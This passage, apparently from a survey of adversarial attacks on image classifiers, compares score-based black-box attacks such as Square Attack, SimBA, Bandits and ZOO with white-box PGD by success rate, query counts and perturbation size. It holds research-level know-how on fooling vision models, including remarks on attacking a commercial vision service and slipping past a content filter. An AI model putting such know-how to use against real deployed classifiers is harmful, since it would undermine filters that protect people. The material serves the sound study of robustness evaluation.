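| VGG-16-BN | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 196 | 1,480 |
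| VGG-16-BN | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 360 | 1,210 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 109 | 450 |

On Inception v3, SimBA-DCT has by far the lowest success-only average, 651 queries, but it fails on 35.5% of the images. Its capped average, which counts each failure as 10,000 queries, is 0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000 ≈ 3,970. This is the highest of the three, and Square Attack's is the lowest. The same reversal happens on a smaller scale on ResNet-50.

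The medians support the same conclusion when read as points on the curve. On Inception v3, Square Attack had succeeded on about 46% of the images after 385 queries, Bandits on 45% after 660, and SimBA-DCT on 32% after 564.

Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that averaging queries over each attack's own successes was biased against Square Attack, because its average included hard images on which its rivals failed. They therefore recomputed the averages over images on which all the compared attacks succeeded. On Inception v3, this lowered Square Attack's average from 1,100 queries to 352, while SimBA-DCT's barely changed, from 651 to 647. The recomputed averages for Square Attack and SimBA-DCT were 287 and 563 on ResNet-50, and 217 and 421 on VGG-16-BN. The medians on Inception v3 were further apart than the averages, at 181 for Square Attack and 552 for SimBA-DCT.

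SimBA-DCT's average barely changes because nearly every image it broke is in the joint set. Square Attack also broke many images outside that set. If the joint set is everything SimBA-DCT broke, Square Attack used about 2,800 queries each on the other 28% of the images, and those images account for most of its original average.

The capped average can overstate SimBA's query use, because SimBA can reach its perturbation limit before its query limit. Guo and colleagues show that after T steps of size 0.2 the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is at most 0.2 × √T, so it can reach 5 after 625 steps, or about 900 queries at the 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step they report. Andriushchenko and colleagues generally ran other people's attacks with the suggested settings. If they kept this step size, many of the SimBA-DCT failures probably ended well short of 10,000 queries, and the capped average includes queries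 that the attack never made.

The capped average is therefore better understood as a score that penalizes failures than as a count of queries. In this example, the size of the penalty has little effect on the ranking, since Square Attack beats SimBA-DCT on Inception v3 whenever each failure is counted as more than about 2,100 queries.

On adversarially trained classifiers, the penalty for failed attacks makes up almost all of the capped average. Moon and colleagues attacked one such classifier on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20,000 queries per image. NES, Bandits and their own Parsimonious attack succeeded on 29.5%, 38.6% and 48.0% of the images, respectively. With each failure counted as 20,000 queries, the averages are about 14,900, 13,000 and 11,000. Failures account for about 94% of each average, so the averages add little information beyond the success rates.

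### Averaging over the images that NES broke

Moon and colleagues worried that a stronger attack would look worse because it broke difficult images just before its query budget ran out. So they also averaged each attack's queries over the images that NES, the weakest attack in most of their tests, had broken.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Success rate | Success-only average | Average on images NES broke |
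|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |

Parsimonious needs 33% fewer queries than Bandits when queries are averaged over successful attacks only, and 53% fewer when they are averaged over the images that NES broke. On ImageNet with Inception v3 and ℓ∞ ε = 0.05, the same change in averaging increases the reduction from 30% to 38%.

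The fix works only when the reference attack is the weakest. In a targeted test on ImageNet, NES broke 99.7% of the images and Bandits 92.3%. Bandits' average is 26,421 queries with or without the restriction, so the restriction removed none of its images, and Bandits still benefited from leaving out the images it failed to break. A true joint-success average would have used only images that all the attacks broke.

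A joint-success average counts only the images that every attack in the comparison fools. The weakest attack largely determines which images those are, so adding one poor attack can change every other attack's average, and the images that remain are mostly the easier ones. Joint-success averages from different papers therefore aren't comparable.

The median can also hide poor performance on hard images, as it does in Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks on ResNet-50. Compared with plain SimBA, SimBA-DCT restricts the search to smooth directions, which lowered the median from 7,038 queries to 4,854 but raised the average from 7,899 to 8,824 and reduced the success rate from 100% to 96.5%.

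### Images the classifier already gets wrong

The success rate excludes images that the classifier already mislabels. Counting them as successes at zero queries would raise the success rate and lower the average query count. Guo et al., Moon et al. and Andriushchenko et al. all compute their query statistics on images that the classifier initially classifies correctly.

The effect can be large for adversarially trained classifiers, which make more mistakes on clean images. For Square Attack on the Mądry CIFAR-10 classifier, counting the 12.86% of images misclassified before the attack would raise the success rate from 39.1% to 46.9%. It would also cut the success-only average by 27%, because 27% of the counted successes would have taken zero queries.

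Suya and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet images that all their target networks classified correctly, so every network was tested on the same images. This may also make the sample harder to attack than a random one, since images that several networks get right probably tend to lie further from the decision boundary, the border between one predicted class and the next. Zheng and colleagues found that many different attacks need more queries on images far from the boundary.

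### Success rates from different papers

Query counts depend on the limits under which the attacker worked, and so do success rates. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, compiled the published results of 20 attacks and argued that many of the success rates can't be compared. They describe the conditions for a success with three values, each 0 or 1:

- w_c = 1 if the classifier must mislabel the image;
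- w_q = 1 if the attacker must stay within a query budget;
- w_ε = 1 if the perturbation must stay within ε.

One reported comparison of untargeted attacks on Inception v3 gives success rates of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack. But Square Attack had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM had no distance limit.

The principle is sound, but the details need checking. Mahmood and Rathbun's own results table lists ZO-ADMM at 98%. They also record Square Attack as having no query budget, but Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed it 10,000 queries, so the conditions differed more than their example suggests.

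Matching values of w are also not enough for a fair comparison. Mahmood and Rathbun give the same three values to Square Attack and to P-RGF, which also uses a substitute network. In their table for Inception v3, P-RGF has a 98.1% success rate with 745 queries, ahead of Square Attack's 92.2% with 1,100. But P-RGF had an ℓ2 limit of about 16.43, more than three times Square Attack's. A fair comparison requires the norm, the ε and the budget themselves, as Mahmood and Rathbun acknowledge when they define the strictest conditions.

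Reported results vary between papers even when the attack, network architecture, perturbation limit and query budget match. For untargeted Bandits on Inception v3 with ℓ∞ ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the paper that introduced Bandits reported 95.4% success and an average of 1,117 queries. Moon and colleagues reran it with updated settings and got 94.9% and 1,030, and Andriushchenko and colleagues got 96.6% and 957. The images differed, and Moon and colleagues used a TensorFlow copy of the network while Andriushchenko and colleagues used a PyTorch one. A 15% difference in average queries between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

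Comparisons of average query counts can also mislead when one attack has information the other lacks. Suya and colleagues examined ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute networks and averages 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for Square Attack, which uses none. They then gave Square Attack the same four networks by first trying adversarial images made on them and running Square Attack only on the images where those failed. Its average fell to 117 queries, with a 100% success rate against 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

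### Why a PGD step is not a query

Moon and colleagues list PGD's number of steps, 20 (200 in targeted tests), as its query count. The count is 20 whether PGD breaks 47.2% of the images or 99.9%, so it doesn't reflect how hard the images were to attack. The score-based averages do, because those attacks stop as soon as they succeed.

The larger problem is that each step also gives the attacker the whole gradient, which no single query can provide. There are two natural ways to convert steps into queries, and they disagree wildly:

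- By computing cost, a step is worth roughly two to three queries, so twenty steps cost about as much as 40 to 60.
- By information, a step is worth the d + 1 queries of a full finite-difference estimate. Twenty steps are then worth 61,460 queries on CIFAR-10 and about 5.4 million on Inception v3.

At the second rate, Moon and colleagues' limit of 20,000 queries would cover six steps on CIFAR-10, and their limit of 10,000 on ImageNet would cover less than 4% of one step. Yet the score-based attacks succeeded on most of the ImageNet images, so the second rate overstates how many queries an attacker needs to replace a gradient. The first rate understates it, because an attacker without the weights can't get a gradient from that few queries.

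It is safer to report PGD's steps and restarts separately and compare success rates at a stated query budget. Moon and colleagues partly do this by treating PGD's success rate as an upper bound, although the Parsimonious attack slightly exceeded it on their CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Counting time, money and refusals

Computing time could be a common unit for comparing PGD and score-based attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should report an attacker's local running time along with the query count. Their main evidence comes from transfer attacks, which submit no queries while they search. Researchers usually compare these attacks at equal numbers of iterations, but MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast per iteration as SMI-FGSM. MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse after 100 iterations but better after 30 minutes.

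A similar reversal occurred between two decision-based attacks on Inception v3. BayesOpt, which fits a statistical model to past queries to choose the next one, had the higher success rate with few queries. RayS, which does very little computation between queries, did far better for the same running time.

Square Attack beat the score-based version of BayesOpt on both measures, so the ranking among score-based attacks did not flip. Suya and colleagues did not time PGD in these tests, so their results do not show how many queries take as long as one gradient step.

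Queries to a commercial service also cost money. Guo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which then charged $1.50 per 1,000 images. Some rival attacks could have cost $150 per image, so Guo and colleagues compared SimBA only with LFBA, a decision-based attack they had found to be the most query-efficient alternative. Within 5,000 queries per image, which cost at most $7.50, SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images and LFBA on 25%.

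An attacker who pays per query cares about the total number of queries divided by the number of successful attacks. If every failure uses the full budget, this equals the capped average divided by the success rate. For the ℓ2 attacks on Inception v3, it is about 1,860 queries per success for Square Attack and 2,570 for Bandits. For SimBA-DCT, it is 6,150 if failures use all 10,000 queries, but only about 1,150 if they stop at 900.

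By that measure, SimBA-DCT appears to need fewer queries than Square Attack, but a Square Attack user can also stop early. If every run stopped at 385 queries, the attack would still succeed on 46% of the images, using at most 830 queries per success.

Some attackers worry more about being caught, and Suya and colleagues note that each query risks detection. If the target is a filter that refuses forbidden images, it refuses every query of an untargeted score-based attack but the last, which succeeds. A decision-based attacker typically starts from an image that already gets through and moves it towards the forbidden one, so the filter refuses only some of the queries. An attack with a higher query count could therefore trigger fewer refusals.

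## How large is the success-rate gap on standard classifiers?

Under the limits that papers on score-based attacks usually set, PGD and the best score-based attacks both fool an undefended ImageNet network on nearly every image, and their success rates differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. The gap widens when the perturbation limit is tighter, and it can exceed 50 points when the attacker must make the network predict a chosen class within a modest query budget.

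### The usual test: ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on three standard networks, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Each cell below gives the failure rate (100% minus the success rate), followed by the average number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
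| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| DFO-CMA | 0.8%, 630 | 0.0%, 270 | 0.1%, 219 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

DFO-CMA uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the change in each tile of the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the DFO-CMA and Parsimonious results from the original papers and ran the other three attacks themselves.

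The table has no white-box row, but Moon and colleagues ran PGD on Inception v3 at the same ε. They used 20 steps of size 0.01 on 10,000 images that the network initially classified correctly. PGD succeeded on 99.9% of them. With at most 10,000 queries per image, Parsimonious succeeded on 98.5%, Bandits on 94.9% and NES on 80.3%, leaving gaps to PGD of 1.4, 5.0 and 19.6 points.

Square Attack's 99.7% success rate is 0.2 points below PGD's 99.9%, but the two figures come from different papers, which used different images and different copies of Inception v3. Square Attack's 0.3% failure rate on at most 1,000 images means three failures or fewer, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 0.9%, a range that includes PGD's 0.1%. The data therefore don't establish that PGD is stronger than Square Attack in this setting.

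Coding mistakes can also affect measured failure rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the Bandits code chose the images it counted as correctly classified without first rescaling pixel values as the networks expected. The Bandits paper had reported a failure rate of 8.4% on VGG-16-BN. After fixing the bug, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 2.0% in their own run.

### What a success rate near 100% can't show

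A direct PGD run on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN would add little to the success-rate comparison. Square Attack had a failure rate of 0.0% on at most 1,000 images, which means it broke every image, so no version of PGD could have broken more.

Success rate can't rank two attacks that have both reached 100%, which is called saturation, even if one gets there easily and the other only just manages. On ResNet-50, the success rates of SignHunter and Square Attack differ by 0.1 points, or one image, although SignHunter averages 129 queries and Square Attack averages 73. DFO-CMA also reaches 100% there, with an average of 270 queries. Query counts can still separate score-based attacks from one another, but PGD doesn't have a comparable count.

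When PGD's success rate is close to 100%, it also doesn't show how much smaller ε could be before PGD starts to fail. Moon and colleagues measured the same 99.9% success rate for PGD at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05. Experimenters can avoid this ceiling by lowering ε until one of the attacks begins to fail, or by measuring the smallest perturbation each attack needs.

### The gap at smaller ε

An ε of 0.05 is 12.75/255, more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so the usual test is easier for score-based attacks than one at 4/255 would be. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose 0.05 because earlier papers on score-based attacks had used it, and they note that every attack they considered produces visible perturbations at this size.

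Moon and colleagues repeated their Inception v3 comparison at two smaller limits, again with 10,000 queries. These are the success rates:

| ε | PGD | Parsimonious | Bandits | NES | Gap, PGD to Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 80.3% | 1.4 points |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 74.8% | 4.0 points |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 48.2% | 18.2 points |

Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 lowered the success rate of PGD by 0.4 points and that of Parsimonious by 17.2 points. The gap between NES and PGD reached 51.3 points. Parsimonious also used more queries per success, averaging 2,141 at ε = 0.01 compared with 722 at ε = 0.05, and its capped average rose from about 860 to about 3,610.

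A linear approximation suggests why a small ε hurts score-based attacks so much more. Let m be the classifier's margin on the original picture and g the gradient of the margin. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by ε and moves a share a of them in the right direction, weighting each value by the size of its gradient. The margin then falls by

ε ‖g‖₁ (2a − 1),

and the attack succeeds if this exceeds m. With random signs a is about one half and the margin hardly moves. If ε is five times smaller, 2a − 1 must be five times larger. An image that needed 55% of the signs right at ε = 0.05 would need 75% at ε = 0.01.

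In the random-sign experiment from *Prior Convictions*, about 60% of the signs were right at a step of 0.05. In the linear approximation, the same fall in margin at ε = 0.01 would require every sign to be right. A score-based attacker must use queries to get more signs right, while a PGD attacker doesn't. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits the pattern in the table.

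Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the widening gap. Moon and colleagues were concerned that NES and Bandits might be sensitive to ε, so they searched for new settings at the smaller limits, using grids of 27 combinations for NES and 81 for Bandits. An attacker facing an unknown network would have to spend queries on such a search or go without it. In a separate test at ε = 0.05, changing the settings of Bandits affected its results more than changing the initial block size, the only setting in Parsimonious, affected that method's results. The published gaps may therefore be smaller than those a real attacker using Bandits would face.

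Square Attack, a stronger score-based attack, closes much of the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran it at ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), where they describe the perturbations as imperceptible.

| Network | Failure rate at 0.05 | Failure rate at 4/255 | Average queries at 0.05 | Average queries at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 5.4% | 197 | 1,013 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 73 | 652 |
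| VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 0.5% | 31 | 424 |

On ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, no white-box attack could beat these results by more than half a point, even at the leaderboard's perturbation limit. On Inception v3 the gap is probably about 5 points. PGD succeeded on 99.5% of Moon and colleagues' images at ε = 0.01, and a larger limit only makes the attack easier, so PGD should fail on at most about 0.5% at 4/255, again assuming that the two copies of the network behave alike.

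Parsimonious failed on 4.1% of the Inception v3 images at ε = 0.03, while Square Attack failed on 5.4% at a limit just over half as large. Some of the 18-point gap at ε = 0.01 may therefore come from the weakness of the older attacks rather than from the lack of gradients. Running Square Attack at ε = 0.01 would show how much.

The gap is probably widest at an ε below 0.01, because at 0.01 PGD's success rate had barely dropped while those of the score-based attacks were falling quickly.

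### Targeted attacks

Moon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. They raised the budget to 100,000 queries per image and ran PGD for 200 steps of size 0.001. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used random targets, with the same ε and query budget, on their own copy of the network.

| Attack | Run by | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
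|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Moon and colleagues | 100% | – | – |
| Parsimonious | Moon and colleagues | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 |
| NES | Moon and colleagues | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 |
| Bandits | Moon and colleagues | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 |
| SignHunter | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 98.9% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 100.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

The SignHunter figure comes from only 100 test images, so its 1.1% failure rate is one picture.

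With this budget, success rates saturate again, and all the score-based attacks except Bandits come within about a percentage point of PGD. The NES attack did nearly as well in the paper that introduced it, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), where it succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries and a limit of one million queries per image.

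Successful targeted attacks take many more queries, though. Square Attack's average rises from 197 queries in the untargeted test to 4,584, and Parsimonious's rises about tenfold. If the targeted attacks had stopped at 10,000 queries, the limit in the untargeted tests, NES and Bandits would each have succeeded on fewer than half of the images, because their median query counts are above 10,000. PGD would have led both by more than 50 percentage points.

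NES succeeded more often on targeted attacks (99.7%) than on untargeted ones (80.3%), even though targeted attacks are harder, because it was allowed 100,000 queries for the former and only 10,000 for the latter. Any image that the network assigns to the chosen wrong class is also misclassified, so the targeted result shows that NES can fool Inception v3 on nearly every image with 100,000 queries. Most of its untargeted failures were probably images on which it ran out of queries, and its 19.6-point gap to PGD mostly reflects the 10,000-query limit.

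Targeted ℓ2 attacks are harder for all three score-based attacks that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. On Inception v3, with an ℓ2 limit of 5, 200 images and at most 60,000 queries, Bandits failed on 24.5% of images, SimBA-DCT on 25.5% and Square Attack on 33.5%. Without a PGD run in the same setting, these failure rates give only upper limits on the gap, of about 25 to 34 points depending on the attack.

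*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, suggests that Square Attack may be weak at targeted attacks because random search may be less efficient than following a gradient. The ℓ2 result gives this some support, since Bandits, which estimates gradients, failed on 18 fewer of the 200 images. In ℓ∞, however, Square Attack succeeded more often than Bandits and needed less than a fifth as many queries on average. The weakness therefore seems specific to the ℓ2 version of the attack rather than common to random search in general.

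### Newer architectures

All of these comparisons use convolutional networks, and results vary even among those. Inception v3 resisted Square Attack more than ResNet-50 or VGG-16-BN did in every untargeted test. It takes larger input images, but the experiments don't separate the effect of image size from that of the rest of the design.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested three networks with dilated convolutions, a less common design whose filters read pixels some distance apart. A small square therefore doesn't fill the filter's window in the way their argument for squares assumes. Square Attack still broke every image on all three networks at ε = 0.05, with averages of 48 to 86 queries, so PGD could not have had a higher success rate.

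Vision transformers differ more because they cut the picture into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and compute how the patches relate to one another, instead of sliding small filters over the picture. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, also begins by cutting the picture into patches, though smaller ones. The Square Attack tests described above predate both designs.

Square Attack's default schedule may suit models that use 16 × 16 patches less well than convolutional networks. On an image 224 pixels wide, its squares shrink to 13 pixels wide after 1,000 of the 10,000 queries, too small to cover a whole patch. That might not matter on an undefended network if the attack succeeds on most images within a few hundred queries, as it does on ResNet-50, but it is a reason to test patch-based models rather than assume the convolutional results apply.

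The closest evidence is on attacks that see only the model's predicted label, not its scores. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) compared decision-based ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet. Some convolutional networks were easier to fool than the transformers, but ResNet-50 was harder to fool than DeiT-T, DeiT-S, DeiT-B and Swin-T. The paper's own attack, built for transformers, had the highest success rate on every transformer except Swin-S.

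A score-based attacker can ignore the scores and run any of these decision-based attacks, so transformers offer no general protection against score-based attackers either. But results for decision-based attacks don't measure the gap between Square Attack and PGD on a vision transformer, so they can't show whether it is near zero, as it is on ResNet-50.

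## How much larger a perturbation does a score-based attack need?

On an undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack already breaks every image, so success rates can't separate it from PGD, but the perturbation size each attack needs still can. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) measured this size for white-box and score-based attacks on the same classifiers. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.030 for a white-box attack closely related to PGD. Among the score-based attacks, NES needed 0.048, which is 60% larger, and the later NATTACK needed 0.030, the same as the white-box attack.

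Earlier experiments in the ℓ2 norm gave perturbation-size ratios between about 1 and 3. Some score-based attacks had much higher ratios, partly because they stopped at their first success without shrinking the perturbation.

### Reading the gap sideways

Each attack has a robustness–perturbation curve ρ(ε), the share of pictures for which d(x), the smallest successful perturbation it found, is larger than ε.

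To measure the horizontal distance between two such curves, choose a level of robust accuracy r and find, for each attack A,

ε_A(r) = the smallest ε at which attack A brings robust accuracy down to r.

The perturbation-size gap at r is the ratio ε_S(r) / ε_W(r), where S is the score-based attack and W is the white-box attack. A ratio of 1.5 at r = 50% means that the score-based attack needs a perturbation limit 50% larger than the white-box attack does to bring the classifier down to the same r, though the two attacks may succeed on different images.

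If pictures that the classifier gets wrong from the start have distance zero, ε_A(50%) is the median of d(x), and the ratio of two medians is the gap at that one level. The mean covers every level. A picture stays in the count from ε = 0 up to ε = d(x), so it adds exactly d(x) to the area under the curve, and

∫ ρ(ε) dε = the mean of d(x).

The difference between two attacks' mean distances is the area between their curves. A few very resistant images can raise the mean considerably without changing the median.

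If an attack never breaks an image, that image has no distance, and one such image makes the area infinite. Scionis and colleagues therefore stop the integral at the ε where the attacks in their pool have together broken every image. A failure then counts as that ε, much as the capped average counts a failed attack as the full query budget. Many older papers instead average only over successes.

### ZOO against the Carlini–Wagner attack

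Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, compared a score-based attack directly with the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W). The C&W attack looks for the picture x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · f(x),

where x₀ is the original picture and f is positive until the attack succeeds and zero afterwards. Once f reaches zero, only the distance is left to reduce, so the attacker goes on shrinking the perturbation. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and on the small-picture datasets the attacker tried up to nine values of it.

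ZOO (zeroth order optimization) minimises the same kind of expression, but estimates the gradient with finite differences. Each iteration does this for 128 randomly chosen pixel values, using two queries for each, or 256 in total. In the untargeted tests, Chen and colleagues attacked 200 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 150 ImageNet images on Inception v3. In the targeted tests, they aimed each of 100 images at all nine wrong classes, for 900 attacks per dataset. The C&W attack succeeded every time.

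| Test | C&W mean ℓ2 | ZOO mean ℓ2 | Ratio | ZOO success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.481 | 1.496 | 1.01 | 100% |
| MNIST, targeted | 2.007 | 1.987 | 0.99 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.180 | 0.200 | 1.11 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.380 | 0.399 | 1.05 | 96.8% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.373 | 1.199 | 3.21 | 88.9% |

ZOO seems to beat the white-box C&W attack in the targeted MNIST test, but it failed on about ten of the 900 attacks. If the averages cover only successes, and ZOO only equalled C&W where it succeeded, C&W's average distance on those ten would have to be about 3.7 to produce the 0.99 ratio. That is less than twice C&W's overall mean and quite plausible for the ten hardest cases, so the ratio is weak evidence that ZOO found smaller perturbations.

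The untargeted ratios on MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't have this problem, and both are close to 1. They probably differ because ZOO updated each pixel value more times on MNIST. It ran 3,000 iterations there for each value of c, enough to update each of the 784 pixel values about 490 times. On CIFAR-10 it ran 1,000 iterations, enough to update each of the 3,072 values about 42 times. The C&W attack updated every value in each of its 1,000 iterations.

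The ImageNet ratio of 3.21 is probably also due to the perturbation's low resolution. To save queries, Chen and colleagues searched a perturbation of only 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarged it to the network's 299 × 299 input. Each of the 3,072 values received about 62 updates, more than on CIFAR-10, but an enlarged perturbation can't reproduce the fine detail of the best one. They also stopped after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, and expected more iterations to improve both the success rate and the distance.

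Restricted to a coarse 32 × 32 grid, ZOO could not fool Inception v3 on a photograph of a bagel, even with any wrong class allowed. Chen and colleagues then attacked the same photograph with "grand piano" as the target. This attack failed without larger grids but succeeded when they enlarged the grid to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 during the search. The first success came at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and after 20,000 iterations the perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 3.43.

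### The price of a quick first success

Chen and colleagues report running times instead of query counts. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, reran ZOO to count its queries and compared it with their own attack, which uses fewer. AutoZOOM estimates the gradient from one random direction at a time, which takes two queries per iteration instead of ZOO's 256. Like ZOO on ImageNet, it searches for a small pattern and enlarges it, either by ordinary resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from a compressed form.

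The table gives the mean number of queries up to the first success, and the ratio of AutoZOOM's mean distance at that point to ZOO's. The targeted rows use the autoencoder version and the untargeted rows use resizing.

| Test | ZOO queries | AutoZOOM queries | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 13,325 | 510 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 10,015 | 259 | 1.43 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 2,226,405 | 13,525 | 3.20 |
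| MNIST, untargeted | 7,857 | 99 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 3,958 | 86 | 1.12 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 271,628 | 1,695 | 1.30 |

AutoZOOM reached its first success with 26 to 165 times fewer queries than ZOO, usually at a somewhat larger distance. The 3.20 figure is probably too high, because ZOO succeeded in 76% of the 50 targeted ImageNet attacks and AutoZOOM in all of them, so ZOO's mean leaves out the images that were hardest for it to attack.

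Changing a setting within one attack can alter the perturbation size as much as switching to another attack. When Tu and colleagues raised ZOO's starting weight on the loss term that encourages misclassification from 0.1 to 10, its queries on targeted CIFAR-10 fell from 25,538 to 10,015, but its perturbations at the first success were 48% larger.

ZOO and AutoZOOM can both keep shrinking the perturbation after they succeed. At that stage AutoZOOM averages its estimates over several random directions per step, and on ImageNet the gain in distance levelled off at four directions. Tu and colleagues report that AutoZOOM needed 99.35% fewer queries than ZOO to reach the same distortion on ImageNet, but the threshold they used was nearly five times ZOO's mean distance at first success, and above AutoZOOM's own mean. AutoZOOM can therefore meet a loose limit with few queries, but the comparison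 doesn't show whether it can get as close to the original image as ZOO does.

SimBA does not try to shrink its perturbation, which reaches an ℓ2 size of 0.2 × √T after T accepted steps. The attack stops as soon as the classifier is wrong. Guo and colleagues compared average perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Average queries | Average ℓ2 size | Success rate |
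|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

Bandits' 5.00 equals the ℓ2 limit that papers commonly set for this attack, which suggests that nearly every perturbation reached the limit. The figure therefore mostly reflects that limit rather than a measured distance. A smaller limit would lower Bandits' figure in this column, but it would also lower the attack's success rate.

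SimBA's average perturbation size also depends on its step size. Guo and colleagues found that the probability of the true class falls almost in proportion to the step size. Halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 should therefore about double the number of steps needed, from T to 2T. The final perturbation would then be 0.1 × √(2T), which is 29% smaller than 0.2 × √T, and the attack would use about twice as many queries. The number of unused directions limits how far the attacker can take this, but SimBA's distances clearly aren't the smallest that the method could reach.

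Targeted results on CIFAR-10 suggest how much stopping early enlarges the perturbation. The mean ℓ2 size was 0.38 for C&W and 0.40 for ZOO, which both kept shrinking the perturbation, against 2.04 for SimBA, which stopped at first success, and 3.53 for AutoZOOM, also measured at first success. SimBA attacked a different network, so the factor of five between it and C&W is only rough. Lack of gradient access probably does not explain most of that gap, since ZOO had no gradient access either.

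Unit conversions can also add errors. Guo and colleagues list AutoZOOM's average perturbation size on targeted ImageNet attacks as 26.74. Tu and colleagues reported 1.36 × 10⁻⁴ per pixel value, which gives 26.74 when multiplied by 256 × 256 × 3. But their attack used images 299 pixels wide, for which the total is 36.5.

### Measuring PGD's distance

ℓ∞ PGD pushes most pixel values to the edge of the ε-ball on both easy and hard images, so the measured size of its perturbations would mostly be ε.

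For each picture, Dong and colleagues used binary search to find the smallest ε at which each attack succeeded, including the score-based attacks that work inside a fixed ball. This gives every attack a distance for every picture, but each ε tried needs a fresh attack. They capped the score-based attacks at 20,000 queries per run, so trying ten values of ε could take up to 200,000 queries on one picture.

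The benchmark covers 16 classifiers, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, and 15 attacks. The attacks come from 12 methods, three of which are counted twice because they appear as both white-box and transfer attacks. For each attack and classifier, Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε at a fixed attack strength, and accuracy against attack strength (iterations or queries) at a fixed ε.

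Dong and colleagues left out PGD because, they said, it often performs much like the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. In their appendix, BIM takes 20 steps of size 0.15ε at each ε. NES and SPSA use 100 random directions per step, which takes 200 queries and allows them 100 steps. NATTACK learns a bell-shaped distribution around the image instead of estimating a gradient, and adjusts the distribution until samples from it are likely to fool the classifier. It uses 100 samples per iteration.

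These are the median ℓ∞ distances over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, for untargeted attacks:

| Classifier | BIM | NATTACK | SPSA | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-56 (standard) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| PGD-AT (adversarially trained) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| TRADES (adversarially trained) | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| Convex (certified training) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
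| DeepDefense (trained with a penalty) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ADP (three networks combined) | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| JPEG (compresses the input) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| RSE (adds random noise) | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.208 | 0.293 |

Each median is the perturbation size at which robust accuracy crosses 50%, as the figures for PGD-AT confirm. BIM left 48.3% accuracy at 8/255 (0.0314), so accuracy must have crossed 50% at a slightly smaller perturbation, which matches the median of 0.030. A median over only the images the classifier initially got right would have been larger than 8/255.

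On PGD-AT, NES needs 1.6 times BIM's ε to reduce accuracy to 50%, SPSA needs 1.4 times, and NATTACK needs no more than BIM. The ratios are similar on TRADES and Convex, at about 1.5 to 1.6 for NES and 1.3 for SPSA.

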